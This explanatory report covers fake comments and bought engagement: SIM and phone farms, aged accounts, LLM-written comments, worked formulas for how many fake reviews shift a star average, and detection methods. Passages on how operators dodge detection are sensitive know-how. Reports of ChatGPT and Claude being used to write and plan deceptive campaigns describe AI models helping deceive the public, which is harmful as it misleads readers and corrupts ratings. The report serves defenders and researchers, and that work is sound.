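# Fake comments and bought engagement: how they are generated, how they distort online scores, and how platforms detect them

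## What fake engagement is and why it pays

Fake engagement, or inauthentic engagement, means comments, reviews, likes, follows, views or stars that do not reflect a person's own opinion or interest. Businesses, musicians and political campaigns buy it because people treat these counts as evidence of quality, and platforms use software that ranks content on the same basis. Software can now generate praise and complaints in any quantity, and accounts to post them are cheap to buy.

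New York magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026) reports that Jesse Coren and Andrew Spelman, the founders of the music marketing agency Chaotic Good Projects, gave a live interview to a Billboard reporter at the South by Southwest festival in March 2026. They said they used sock puppets (accounts with invented owners) to manufacture enthusiasm for artists, which Spelman called "trend simulation". Michigan Public (2026) reported that most of the fans' anger fell on the Brooklyn rock band Geese, after news that the agency had orchestrated the band's buzz on TikTok. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, in *A ‘Psy Op’ in Indie Rock*, described the alleged method as a network of accounts that post an artist's material.

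Nobody outside the agency can tell how much the campaign achieved. In *Chaotic Good, Explained*, Chartmetric called the available data inconclusive and pointed out that an artist who paid a few dollars to promote a single post would still be on the client list. Chart manipulation is as old as the music business, as DW noted in *Fake TikTok fans and pop music's 'unethical' marketing* (2026), but the scale is newer. Joe Lim, who ran the company Floodify, told New York magazine that it operated 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak, and that on a typical day it posted 50,000 videos that looked like ordinary users' posts.

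Astroturfing is organised support made to look like the spontaneous opinion of many people. An engagement seller is a business that sells likes, comments, followers or views in fixed quantities. Some sellers use a phone farm, a rack of real phones controlled by software, to make many accounts look like ordinary users. A comment generator is software, now usually built on a language model, that writes comments, reviews or replies and often posts them too.

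Buyers of fake engagement usually want to change a number. A reputation score is a number that a site computes from ratings or counts, such as a star average, and that readers and ranking systems use as a sign of quality. A sentiment score is an estimate, made by software or by hand, of how favourable a set of comments is.

### Spam, automation, coordination and deception

People often use these four terms interchangeably, but a detector built on the wrong definition will flag the wrong accounts.

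Spam is mostly a matter of volume and nuisance. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes it in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* as a broad term for content "designed to be shared in deceptive and annoying ways", which can be automated or coordinated. It doesn't have to be either, since Meta's *Spam* policy forbids posting at very high frequencies "either manually or automatically".

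Automation means that software does the writing or posting. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes social bots, which are automated accounts, from trolls, which people run by hand to disrupt or deceive. Coordination means that several actors work together towards a goal, which boycotts and protests require as much as disinformation does.

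Deception about who is speaking is what damages a score, because it makes one interested party look like many disinterested ones. In *Beyond Disinformation*, Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) sort campaigns by whether the content is careless with evidence, whether the actors are inauthentic, whether they coordinate, and whether they hide any of this. Parody and openly partisan advocacy usually pass the last test, as does plain anonymity. Someone who conceals their name from a dangerous government misrepresents nothing unless they also pretend to be someone else.

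| | Honest about who is speaking | Deceptive about who is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | A real customer asks an AI model to phrase her own opinion of a kettle and posts it from her own account | A comment generator posts praise from hundreds of invented customers |
| Not automated | A fan club openly asks its members to vote for a song | A restaurant owner's relatives post reviews as if they were ordinary diners |

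Fake reviews commonly come from a business owner's relatives. The Harvard Crimson reported that some businesses hire companies to post fake reviews on the review site Yelp, while others ask family and friends to praise them and criticize competitors.

The table has no row or column for coordination because coordination can occur in almost any cell. The fan club and the relatives both coordinate. A detector that checks only for coordination will flag the fan club, and one that checks only for machine-written text will flag the woman with the kettle and miss the relatives.

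Engagement can be inauthentic even when it comes from real people using their real names. For example, Meta's spam policy forbids a page from entering everyone who likes it into a cash draw. Likes gained this way reflect interest in the money rather than in the page.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Coordinated inauthentic behavior means accounts working together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. Facebook popularized the term. The company used it in Meta's *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018), which announced on 31 July 2018 that it had taken down 32 Pages and accounts, some connected to protests planned in Washington the following week. In October, Gleicher and Rodriguez (2018) defined it in *Removing Additional Inauthentic Activity from Facebook* as networks of accounts or Pages that mislead others about who they are and what they are doing. They also wrote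 that most inauthentic activity on Facebook was spam, usually motivated by money rather than politics. The line between spam and coordinated inauthentic behavior was loose at that stage. A list of past takedowns that Gleicher (2018) published in December includes 559 Pages and 251 accounts that Facebook had removed for breaking its rules on both.

A year later, Gleicher (2019) argued in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of what manipulation campaigns post is not provably false and would be acceptable from an authentic speaker, so Facebook would judge behaviour rather than content. It would use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" only where fake accounts were central to the operation, and would then remove every account directly involved, real or fake. It put fake engagement for profit in a lower tier, with penalties ranging from a warning or a lower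 ranking to removal. By the time of Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), the definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour also required an attempt to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

Meta has since dropped that requirement. Its current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy reserves the term for "particularly sophisticated forms" of deception by networks, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta also removed older clauses about misleading people over the popularity of content, including one titled "Inauthentic Engagement". The ban on buying and selling likes, shares, views and follows is now in the spam policy, so Meta's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour are not the place to find the volume of purchased likes.

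Researchers object that platforms define manipulation themselves, run the detectors and decide which cases to publish. Mannocci and colleagues argue that platforms' definitions follow immediate pressures more than any theory, and the definitions differ considerably. Twitter's 2018 definition of "information operation" covered only manipulation it could attribute to a government or state-linked actor, while Reddit's "content manipulation" includes spam and vote-rigging. Counts from different platforms therefore can't be compared directly.

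Hurcombe (2025), as summarized in the literature review *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, goes further, arguing that the term lets Meta place responsibility outside the company and draws attention away from the design of its own platforms. Thiele (2025), discussed in the same review, would test for manipulation instead of inauthenticity, partly because inauthenticity is a poor test on sites where everyone uses a pseudonym. Graham (2026) found that "botting" is often a form of participatory culture, so even the fan club in the table is a less clear example than it looks. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, stress that mistakes harm activists when platforms silence them without explaining why.

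This weakens any count based on the networks Meta has published, because readers see only the cases Meta selects and cannot tell how many it missed or wrongly removed. Meta says its reports do not cover all its enforcement. These gaps do not show that the published networks were innocent.

### What one false vote does

A comment with many early upvotes tends to collect many later ones, but this may be because the comment is good rather than because early votes influence later voters. To test for influence, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, assigned the first vote at random. They worked with a news site, which they could not name for legal reasons, where users vote comments up or down. They tracked 101,281 comments over five months (UPI, 2013). According to a newspaper report on the website of Observatório da Imprensa, 4,049 comments received one arbitrary upvote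 as soon as they appeared and 1,942 received one arbitrary downvote. The rest, about 95,000, served as the control group.

The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first person to see an untreated one. Upvoted comments had final scores 25% higher on average. Aral's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the site's mean score as only 1.9, so the increase was small in absolute terms. Upvoted comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more.

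Downvotes, by contrast, attracted some further downvotes, but even more readers corrected them, and the two reactions cancelled out. According to MIT News, the herding appeared in topics including politics, business, and culture and society, but not in others such as economics, IT and general news.

Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team could track when the same users voted up, voted down or abstained over time. Comments given a false vote attracted more votes, but there was little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. The same groups of people voted up more often, so at least part of the effect came from a change of opinion rather than from drawing friendlier voters.

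The result does not carry over to every site. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) sampled 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments on Reddit. They randomly upvoted roughly a third of each, downvoted another third, and left the rest alone as a control group. Four days later, they compared the scores after subtracting their own votes. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% but had no clear effect on comments, the type of content Muchnik and colleagues had tested. A downvote cut the final scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. Reddit sorts by score, whereas the earlier site sorted by time, so perhaps a comment that starts with a downvote on Reddit drops down the page before other users can upvote it. If so, malicious downvoting would be a serious threat on Reddit but a minor one on the earlier site.

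A higher ranking can itself attract engagement. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which the researchers randomly gave upvotes to new questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, and compared 22,856 questions with and without them. An upvote there lifts a question in the listings. Among questions with no answer yet, it raised the chance of getting one within four weeks by 7.9 percentage points. A second upvote had no detectable further effect, but the test was too weak to rule out a small one.

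A false vote can therefore influence readers' judgement, the ranking software, or both. Aral points out in MIT Sloan Management Review that even if a site finds and deletes a fake rating, the honest ratings it swayed remain.

### What a star is worth

A restaurant's star rating has a monetary value, unlike votes on a comment. Luca (2011) estimated that value in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* by combining Yelp ratings with revenue records from the Washington State Department of Revenue. The data covered all Seattle restaurants from 2003 to 2009, according to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011).

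Here too, good restaurants earn both more stars and more money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the stars. Luca used the way Yelp rounds its averages to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.24 shows 3 stars, and one with 3.25 shows 3.5. The two are practically the same, so if revenue jumps at the threshold, the display must have caused it. This method, called regression discontinuity, suits the study of fake reviews well because they also change the display without changing the food.

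Luca found that one extra star brought 5 to 9 percent more revenue. For a restaurant that takes in $1 million a year, that is $50,000 to $90,000, and half a star would be worth about half as much if the effect is proportional. A single fake review can be enough to gain that half star, and the account that posts it costs almost nothing compared with the added revenue. If a restaurant has 20 reviews averaging 3.2, one fake five-star review lifts the average to 3.29, and the rating shown on the page rises from 3 to 3.5 stars.

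The whole effect came from independent restaurants. Ratings made no difference to chains, whose customers already know what they will get. Businesses with more to gain from ratings also seem more likely to cheat. The Harvard Crimson reported that in Luca's later work on review fraud, independent businesses were the most likely to solicit fake praise, and restaurants with poor reputations were more prone to it than others. The revenue figures are old and cover only restaurants in one city, so the 5 to 9 percent can't be assumed to hold for an app or a hotel today.

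### The defender's measures and the order of work

Anyone who has to keep such a score accurate needs four quantities. Precision is the share of flagged accounts or comments that are inauthentic. Recall is the share of all inauthentic items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are inauthentic. When the base rate is low, even a small false positive rate can greatly reduce precision.

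Defending against fake engagement starts with learning what sellers offer, since a defender who does not know this will look for the wrong traces. The next step is to estimate the damage to ratings, opinion counts and AI summaries of them. Detection then begins with single accounts and moves on to groups. Some groups act in lockstep, which means that many accounts hit the same targets within the same short periods. Others show up only in a similarity network, a graph that links accounts whose behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. The text of the comments provides further evidence.

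The defender combines these signals, sets a threshold, and decides how to respond to anything above it. A mild response is a liveness check, in which the user of a flagged account must show that they are a live person. Harsher responses hide, remove or give less weight to what the account has posted, and the buyer or seller may face legal action. To find out how much fake engagement still gets through, researchers run purchase tests, in which they buy fake engagement for their own posts and record how much of it the platform removes.

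## How automated comments and engagement are produced and sold

A fake comment usually depends on several suppliers. One business provides a phone number, another may provide the account, and someone has to arrange an internet connection, write the text, post it and collect the money. Each step costs money and leaves evidence, but no single company sees all of it. A platform sees the registration and the posting, while an AI company may see the text earlier. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, explained in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it can often observe an operation while its operators are still building it, but loses sight of it once it goes live.

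### Phone numbers

To confirm that a person is signing up, most large platforms require new users to enter a code sent by text message. Sellers get around this check with farms of thousands of SIM cards that receive the codes for customers, who pay per verification.

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of an account verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the team identified seventeen vendors and kept the ten with the most traffic. Four of these supply the data at any one time, and the others stay in reserve. The index also records how many verifications each vendor has in stock. Because it relies on what vendors advertise, it cannot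 show how many fake accounts people open or what they do with them.

These were the average prices in the year to July 2025:

| Verification | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan, all platforms | $4.93 |
| Australia, all platforms | $3.24 |
| United States, all platforms | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom, all platforms | $0.10 |
| Russia, all platforms | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
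| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| TikTok and LinkedIn, worldwide | $0.11 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Meta (listed apart from Instagram), Grindr and Shopify, worldwide | $0.08 |

At these prices, a thousand verifications cost about $260 in the United States and $4,930 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and the rules require photo identification. One card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. Dek explained that vendors recover the card's cost by selling verifications for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, then profit from sales for all the other platforms. These include small review sites, so the price of a fake account on such a site may have little to do with the site's own defences.

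The full cost of a verified account is higher than the advertised price because many verification attempts fail. In tests with American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90% with another. At those rates, a buyer needs on average almost five attempts per account with the first provider and just over one with the second.

The type of SIM explains much of the difference. A virtual SIM, as Dek uses the term, is a phone number from a company that supplies numbers in bulk to businesses or for internet-connected devices. These numbers are cheap, but they often carry metadata that identifies the supplier, and many platforms block them. A number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary mobile carrier is much harder to tell apart from a normal customer's. A platform can therefore catch some fake accounts by checking the number at registration, but passing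 that check is only weak evidence that an account is real.

Prices also respond to demand. The team studied eight large platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp tie each account to a visible phone number, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, most users wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia.

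The researchers attribute the price increases to influence operations. This is plausible, but price lists do not identify the buyers. Operators may also have used fake accounts on Facebook, even though prices there stayed steady, because they could buy them in any country.

Governments can disrupt this part of the trade, at least locally. In April 2025 the United Kingdom passed Europe's first law against SIM farms. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers. Vendors based in Russia still sold numbers from other countries.

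### Accounts

A new account has no history, which makes it less convincing to readers and more suspicious to social media platforms. Some small vendors resell existing accounts, while others create accounts by hand and "farm" them. Larger operations automate this work. Anthropic found that BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, had sold access to a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. The platform controlled about a thousand fake accounts on X and made each one look active for a while before using it.

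Fake accounts also need to look as if they belong to real people. *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (U.S. Department of Justice, July 2024) announced a search of 968 X accounts and the seizure of two domain names belonging to a Russian bot farm. According to the department, the state broadcaster RT developed the system and Russia's Federal Security Service operated it. The operators used AI to help create fictitious profiles, many of them supposedly American, and promoted messages supporting Russian government objectives. The FBI and its partners published technical details so that platforms could look for the same system elsewhere, and X suspended the remaining accounts.

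When operators create accounts in bulk, the creation dates can expose them. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. More than 250 fake commenting accounts promoted the sites, and most were created in June and July 2025, when the agency set up the sites. Many had AI-generated profile photos, which defenders can't trace to an original as they sometimes can with stolen photos.

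Using older accounts avoids a cluster of creation dates, though the accounts' past activity may not fit their new role. Two Six Technologies tracked pro-Russian and pro-Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. Each group had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts each year, and operators reused old accounts for new campaigns. For example, one account that presented itself as American shared a video smearing Armenia's prime minister during the country's elections.

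Follower lists are another possible clue. Voinea, Hassan and Adamescu (2026), in *The government crisis and manipulation on TikTok*, collected 267,825 follower records from 49 Romanian political accounts and found that 53.1% of the followers had never posted a video. That alone means little, since many real people use TikTok only to watch. The overlap between the lists is more suspicious. For one account, 90% of the followers without videos also followed other accounts in the set, although people who share a political view often follow the same accounts.

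### Devices and connections

A platform can easily link hundreds of accounts that log in from the same computer. Sellers therefore route the accounts' traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from, or run the accounts on real phones.

Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, sells access to a massive phone farm that could run hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts, according to Wilkins in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported that a hacker was able to take over more than 1,000 of the company's phones. The hack also revealed which products the accounts were promoting, often without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. The hacker had told Doublespeed about the vulnerability but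 still had access when the story was published.

404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm, Tries to Post Memes* reported a later breach in which a hacker tried to make the accounts post memes calling the investor the "antichrist". These breaches exposed a weakness of any phone farm. One system controls all the phones, so their activity can reveal that they belong together even if each phone looks like an ordinary user's.

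Phones and SIM cards also make up much of the cost of fake accounts. Dek said that high-quality verifications require physical SIMs and huge banks of phones, and that fake accounts cost more in countries where SIM cards are more expensive.

### From copied text to fitted replies

Copying is the simplest way to produce comments in bulk. An operator posts the same sentence from many accounts or has software change a few words in a template. This costs nothing, but platforms can detect it just by counting repeated text.

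Copied comments are still common. In the Romanian study, Voinea and colleagues examined about 68,400 TikTok comments from 1 April to 11 May 2026, and 52% of them belonged to groups of repeated comments. The most common message was "Călin Georgescu President", in support of a Romanian politician. It appeared 17,268 times, with slight variations, in comments from 9,399 users.

Some of this repetition may be sincere. Supporters repeat slogans, and most of the repeated comments were emojis, which many people use in the same way. The researchers also counted 522 uses of a short prayer, "Doamne ajută" (roughly "God help us"), by 489 users. That looks more like a common phrase than evidence of a campaign.

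Language models let operators of fake accounts write a different comment each time and tailor it to the post it answers. Some early users exposed themselves by accidentally posting the model's refusals. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) reports a search of Twitter, now X, for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests. The search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. The researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase alone would have had a precision of only about 24% as a bot detector.

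While checking these accounts, the researchers noticed that some of the likely bots kept linking to the same three websites. They collected all 1,140 accounts in the search results that linked to any of them and named the network fox8, after one of the sites. The three domains shared an IP address and had been registered within two days in February 2023. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many used selfies stolen from other sites.

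The accounts' recent posts included 1,205 tweets that revealed they came from ChatGPT. In 81% of them, ChatGPT had refused to write something harmful or negative. Another 12% came from requests it could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter to write a reply. These figures don't show what the network usually posted, because ChatGPT was much more likely to return an error message for a forbidden request than for a harmless one. Yang and Menczer could not confirm that ChatGPT had written all the other tweets.

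The links between the accounts provided stronger evidence. The accounts averaged about 14 followers within the network, with little variation, whereas follower counts in ordinary communities are very uneven. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, more than twelve times the 0.016% among other accounts that had posted the same phrase.

Individually, the accounts looked normal. Botometer, a tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, caught almost none of them. The researchers then averaged the scores that OpenAI's text detector gave to each account's tweets. This worked fairly well on a test set with equal numbers of bots and humans, but it flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, or 41%. The researchers manually checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the mistakes came from very short tweets, and even "thank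 you" and "amen" scored above the threshold.

Operators can easily filter out error messages, so those behind fox8 were probably unusually careless. Later operations left clearer evidence with the AI companies than on the platforms. OpenAI's *Operation “High Five”* (2025) describes how people connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, used ChatGPT to support President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. They had it analyse social media posts about politics and suggest themes for replies, then asked it for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually no more than ten words long. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos from five channels that the operation also ran. On Facebook, the comments appeared under news reports from mainstream outlets.

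The comments praised Marcos or criticized Vice-President Sara Duterte. Some called her "Princess Fiona", possibly after the character in *Shrek*. Such short comments contain little evidence of who wrote them. OpenAI could identify them because it had the prompts as well as the text.

Two of the operations in Anthropic's 2026 report produced text in fixed formats. A Kenyan operator requested tweets in batches of exactly 50 and asked for them to look spontaneous. The same operator used this template to advertise retail brands, adding a link to every fifth post in one promotion. A French agency's software rewrote news stories for different political audiences and required a standard structure and exact character limits. Such patterns can remain even when no two texts are the same.

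Generating text costs very little. Yang and Menczer described the price of producing it in bulk through OpenAI's service as nominal, and some operators run models on their own machines. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) described an operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally deployed AI models. OpenAI learned of it because someone involved used ChatGPT to edit progress reports. When operators generate comments on a local model, no AI company has a record of the prompts, so defenders must rely on evidence from the platforms.

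### Posting

The fox8 accounts seem to have shared a similar mix of posts. On average, about a quarter of their activity was original tweets, and the rest was split almost evenly between replies and reposts. Human accounts varied much more in their mix, and Yang and Menczer suspected that one program chose the type and frequency of posts for the whole fox8 network.

By 2025, operators were also using language models to decide how their accounts should respond to posts. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook, each with its own persona and political leaning. The service used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post, based on the client's political aims, and to write replies in the appropriate language.

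When some of a network's accounts ignore a post, the network is harder to detect by looking for many accounts that act on the same post. But the accounts still serve the same clients, so over weeks they may favour the same people and topics.

People who never meet can also coordinate through shared instructions. Anthropic found a network aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group whose members used a common AI agent. The agent's stored memory included approved sources and banned words, and each workspace followed the same instructions. Investigators who look only for messages between the operators could miss this kind of coordination.

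The timing of posts still exposes many operations. The French agency's sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. In Romania, two of the TikTok accounts posted within half an hour of each other 44% of the time. Voinea and colleagues found groups of anonymous accounts that kept almost the same daily schedule for five months, which they considered more suspicious than a burst of activity around a political event.

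The more careful operators now post less. Two Six Technologies found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts halved their output between 2024 and 2026 and posted more slowly. More of the pro-Russian accounts also went quiet for a long stretch each day, as if their owners were asleep. A detector that relies mainly on high volume or round-the-clock activity would miss more of these accounts each year.

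### Payment and customers

Buyers can leave all of this to vendors, the larger of which sell followers and accounts in bulk and even offer customer support. A 2022 study that Dek co-authored found that about €10 bought some 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. A comment cost about five cents, the same as 450 views. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence has tested this market every year since 2019 and found in its sixth test that such services were still widely available.

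The Cambridge researchers noticed that many vendors use Russian or Chinese payment systems, and that the grammar on their websites often suggests Russian authors. Payment records could connect a buyer to a seller, but a platform cannot see them directly when the sale happens on another site.

Marketing firms also operate in this market. The Philippine firm, the French agency and the Istanbul company all ran ordinary businesses, and the Kenyan operator had retail clients. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The group used ChatGPT to write short comments blaming data centres for higher American electricity bills, and posted them while posing as Americans. Another group, whose language suggested links to China's public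 security system, called its own accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a site with comments.

Clients want evidence of what they are paying for, so sellers create more records. The Philippine operation used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of its campaign. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard that showed clients the likes and views for each target, with figures in the millions for one senior official. Anthropic could not verify those figures, and sellers have a reason to inflate them.

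### How much real engagement they won

Most of these operations attracted very little interest from real people:

| Operation | Scale | Real engagement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine marketing firm | Thousands of comments | Single-digit replies, likes or shares at most, and usually none | OpenAI |
| Service with political personas | Over 100 accounts | Interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but nothing went viral | Anthropic |
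| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles and over 250 commenting accounts | Little visible engagement | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 accounts | No evidence of spread to real communities | Anthropic |
| Kenyan political campaign | Batches of 50 tweets | No real audience outside its own network and local influencers | Anthropic |
| Two Chinese groups | Short comments and images | Little or none for most posts | OpenAI |

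Anthropic's figure for the political personas is the number of real accounts that the service interacted with. Some of the owners may not have replied or even noticed.

Other Russian campaigns worked similarly. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described batches of short comments from a content farm linked to the network Rybar, posted by accounts that seemed to come from different parts of the world. OpenAI also found a campaign that wrote comments for Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and judged that it had reached relatively small audiences.

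Two Six Technologies found a similar pattern without using AI companies' records. The typical pro-Russian or pro-Chinese account received one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, however, an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and received 17 to 22 responses per post. Many of those responses came from real people, but some were from other fake accounts. The company's models for finding fake accounts had an average precision of 86%, so some of the accounts it counted were probably authentic.

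Operations reached more people when established media carried their material. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, for content confined to one community on one platform, to Category Six. It placed the Kenyan campaign in Category One and the French and Malaysian operations in Category Two. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a local radio station broadcast its material every day.

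*Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one that combined mass commenting with planted articles. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that false stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns built on fake social media accounts.

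These cases may not be typical, because OpenAI and Anthropic can report only on operators who use their models and get caught. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they had time to build an audience. More successful operators may use other models or hide better.

Fake accounts can affect a score even when few real people engage with them. Replies and shares from real people help show whether a campaign persuaded anyone, but a like or view counter includes fake activity unless the platform removes it. One request on the Malaysian platform was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. If the software had delivered them and X had failed to filter them out, the count would have risen by a million without any more people watching.

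## How fake comments change ratings, opinion counts and AI answers

Each fake view adds one to a view counter, and each fake star adds one to a project's star count on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An average rating is harder to change because the fake reviews are averaged with the genuine ones. The number of fakes a seller needs depends on the number of genuine reviews and the formula the site uses.

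### Star ratings

Take a product with 50 reviews that average 3.8 stars, whose seller wants to reach 4.3. Under a plain mean, the existing reviews are 25 stars short of that target in total (50 × 0.5), and each fake five-star review makes up 0.7 of a star. The seller therefore needs 25 ÷ 0.7 = 35.7, which means 36 fakes. For n genuine reviews with an average of m and a target of t, the number of fakes is:

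n × (t − m) ÷ (5 − t)

Raising an average rating by half a star takes more fake reviews near the top of the scale. A product with 50 genuine reviews needs 125 five-star fakes to go from 4.3 to 4.8. Lowering a competitor's average takes far fewer, because most averages are further from one star than from five. Eleven one-star fakes would take a product with 50 genuine reviews from 3.8 to 3.3.

Rounding also helps the seller. A site that shows one decimal place displays 4.3 once the unrounded average reaches 4.25, which takes only 30 fake reviews.

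Some sites use a Bayesian average, which starts every business with a few imaginary middling ratings so that the first real ones don't swing the score too far. Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, adds seven ratings of 3.5 stars each. With those, the product in the example would start at 3.76 and need 44 fakes to reach 4.3.

With the imaginary reviews included, a business needs eight more fakes to reach 4.3, whether it has 50 genuine reviews or 5,000, so the adjustment protects small businesses' scores far more than large ones'. If a business has no reviews, five fakes give it 5.0 under the plain mean, as would a single one, but about 4.1 under the adjusted formula.

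Trustpilot's score, the TrustScore, also favours recent reviews, though descriptions of the formula differ on whether old reviews still count. According to StackTome's *Why does my TrustScore suddenly jump or drop on Trustpilot?* (2025), the score depends on the number and average rating of reviews from the last 12 months.

Favouring recent reviews makes sense, since a restaurant may have changed its chef, but it also means that a seller needs fewer fakes. Suppose that only ten of the product's 50 reviews are less than a year old, and these also average 3.8. If older reviews don't count, eight fakes are enough to reach 4.3. Reducing the weight of reviews gradually as they age has a milder effect. If the 50 reviews each count, on average, as 0.4 of a new one, they weigh as much as 20 new reviews, and the seller needs 15 fakes. The fakes age too, so the seller has to keep buying more.

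A site can also give less weight to reviewers it has little reason to trust. If a review from a new account counts for a quarter of a normal one, a seller who uses only new accounts needs 143 fakes. The lower weight also penalises honest customers writing their first review, and a seller can get around it by recruiting people with a longer history.

| How the site computes the score | Five-star fakes needed to go from 3.8 to 4.3 |
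|---|---|
| Plain mean of 50 reviews | 36 |
| Plain mean plus seven imaginary reviews of 3.5 | 44 |
| Last 12 months only, with ten genuine reviews | 8 |
| Last 12 months only, plus the seven imaginary reviews | 16 |
| New accounts count for a quarter, and all the fakes come from new accounts | 143 |

In the rows with imaginary reviews, 3.8 is the average of the genuine reviews alone.

### What happened when Amazon sellers bought reviews

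He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Between March and October 2020, the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day. The groups had around 16,000 members each, and sellers posted an average of 568 requests per group per day. Recruits bought the product on Amazon, posted a five-star review and got their money back through PayPal. About 15% of the products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24.

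Amazon marked the reviews as verified purchases because the recruits had bought the product. Sellers accepted only people in the United States who had reviewed products before, and encouraged them to write long reviews with photos. Most systems that discount untrustworthy reviewers would give such reviews full weight.

Most researchers who study fake reviews have to guess which ones are fake, but these researchers found products through the sellers' own advertisements. From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the groups and picked posts roughly at random. Sellers avoided posting links to keep Amazon from noticing where buyers came from, so the assistants had to find each product by searching for the keywords and comparing photos. They identified about 1,500 products. The researchers used the first and last Facebook posts about a product as the approximate start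 and end of its campaign, and collected data on 2,714 competing products for comparison.

After a campaign began, the average rating in each week's reviews rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from around 16 units a week to roughly 20, and the products moved up in Amazon's search results.

These before-and-after figures can't show how much of the increase came from the reviews, because sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. To isolate the reviews' effect, the researchers used a brief period when Amazon sharply changed how it deleted reviews. They concluded that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

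The higher ratings started to fade after about two weeks. Once a campaign ended, sales fell, and average ratings dropped below their level before sellers started buying reviews. The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Part of that increase came from the fake five-star reviews stopping, but the researchers report that the number of one-star reviews rose as well.

The Amazon data count against some economists' argument that fake reviews could be harmless, or even useful, if good new products use them to get noticed. Only 94 of the products were in their first month on the site when their sellers started recruiting reviewers, and the median product already had 45 reviews. The newest products did worst. Among those listed for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months after the campaign. A low rating reflects disappointed expectations as well as poor quality,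 but customers misled by fake praise lose out either way.

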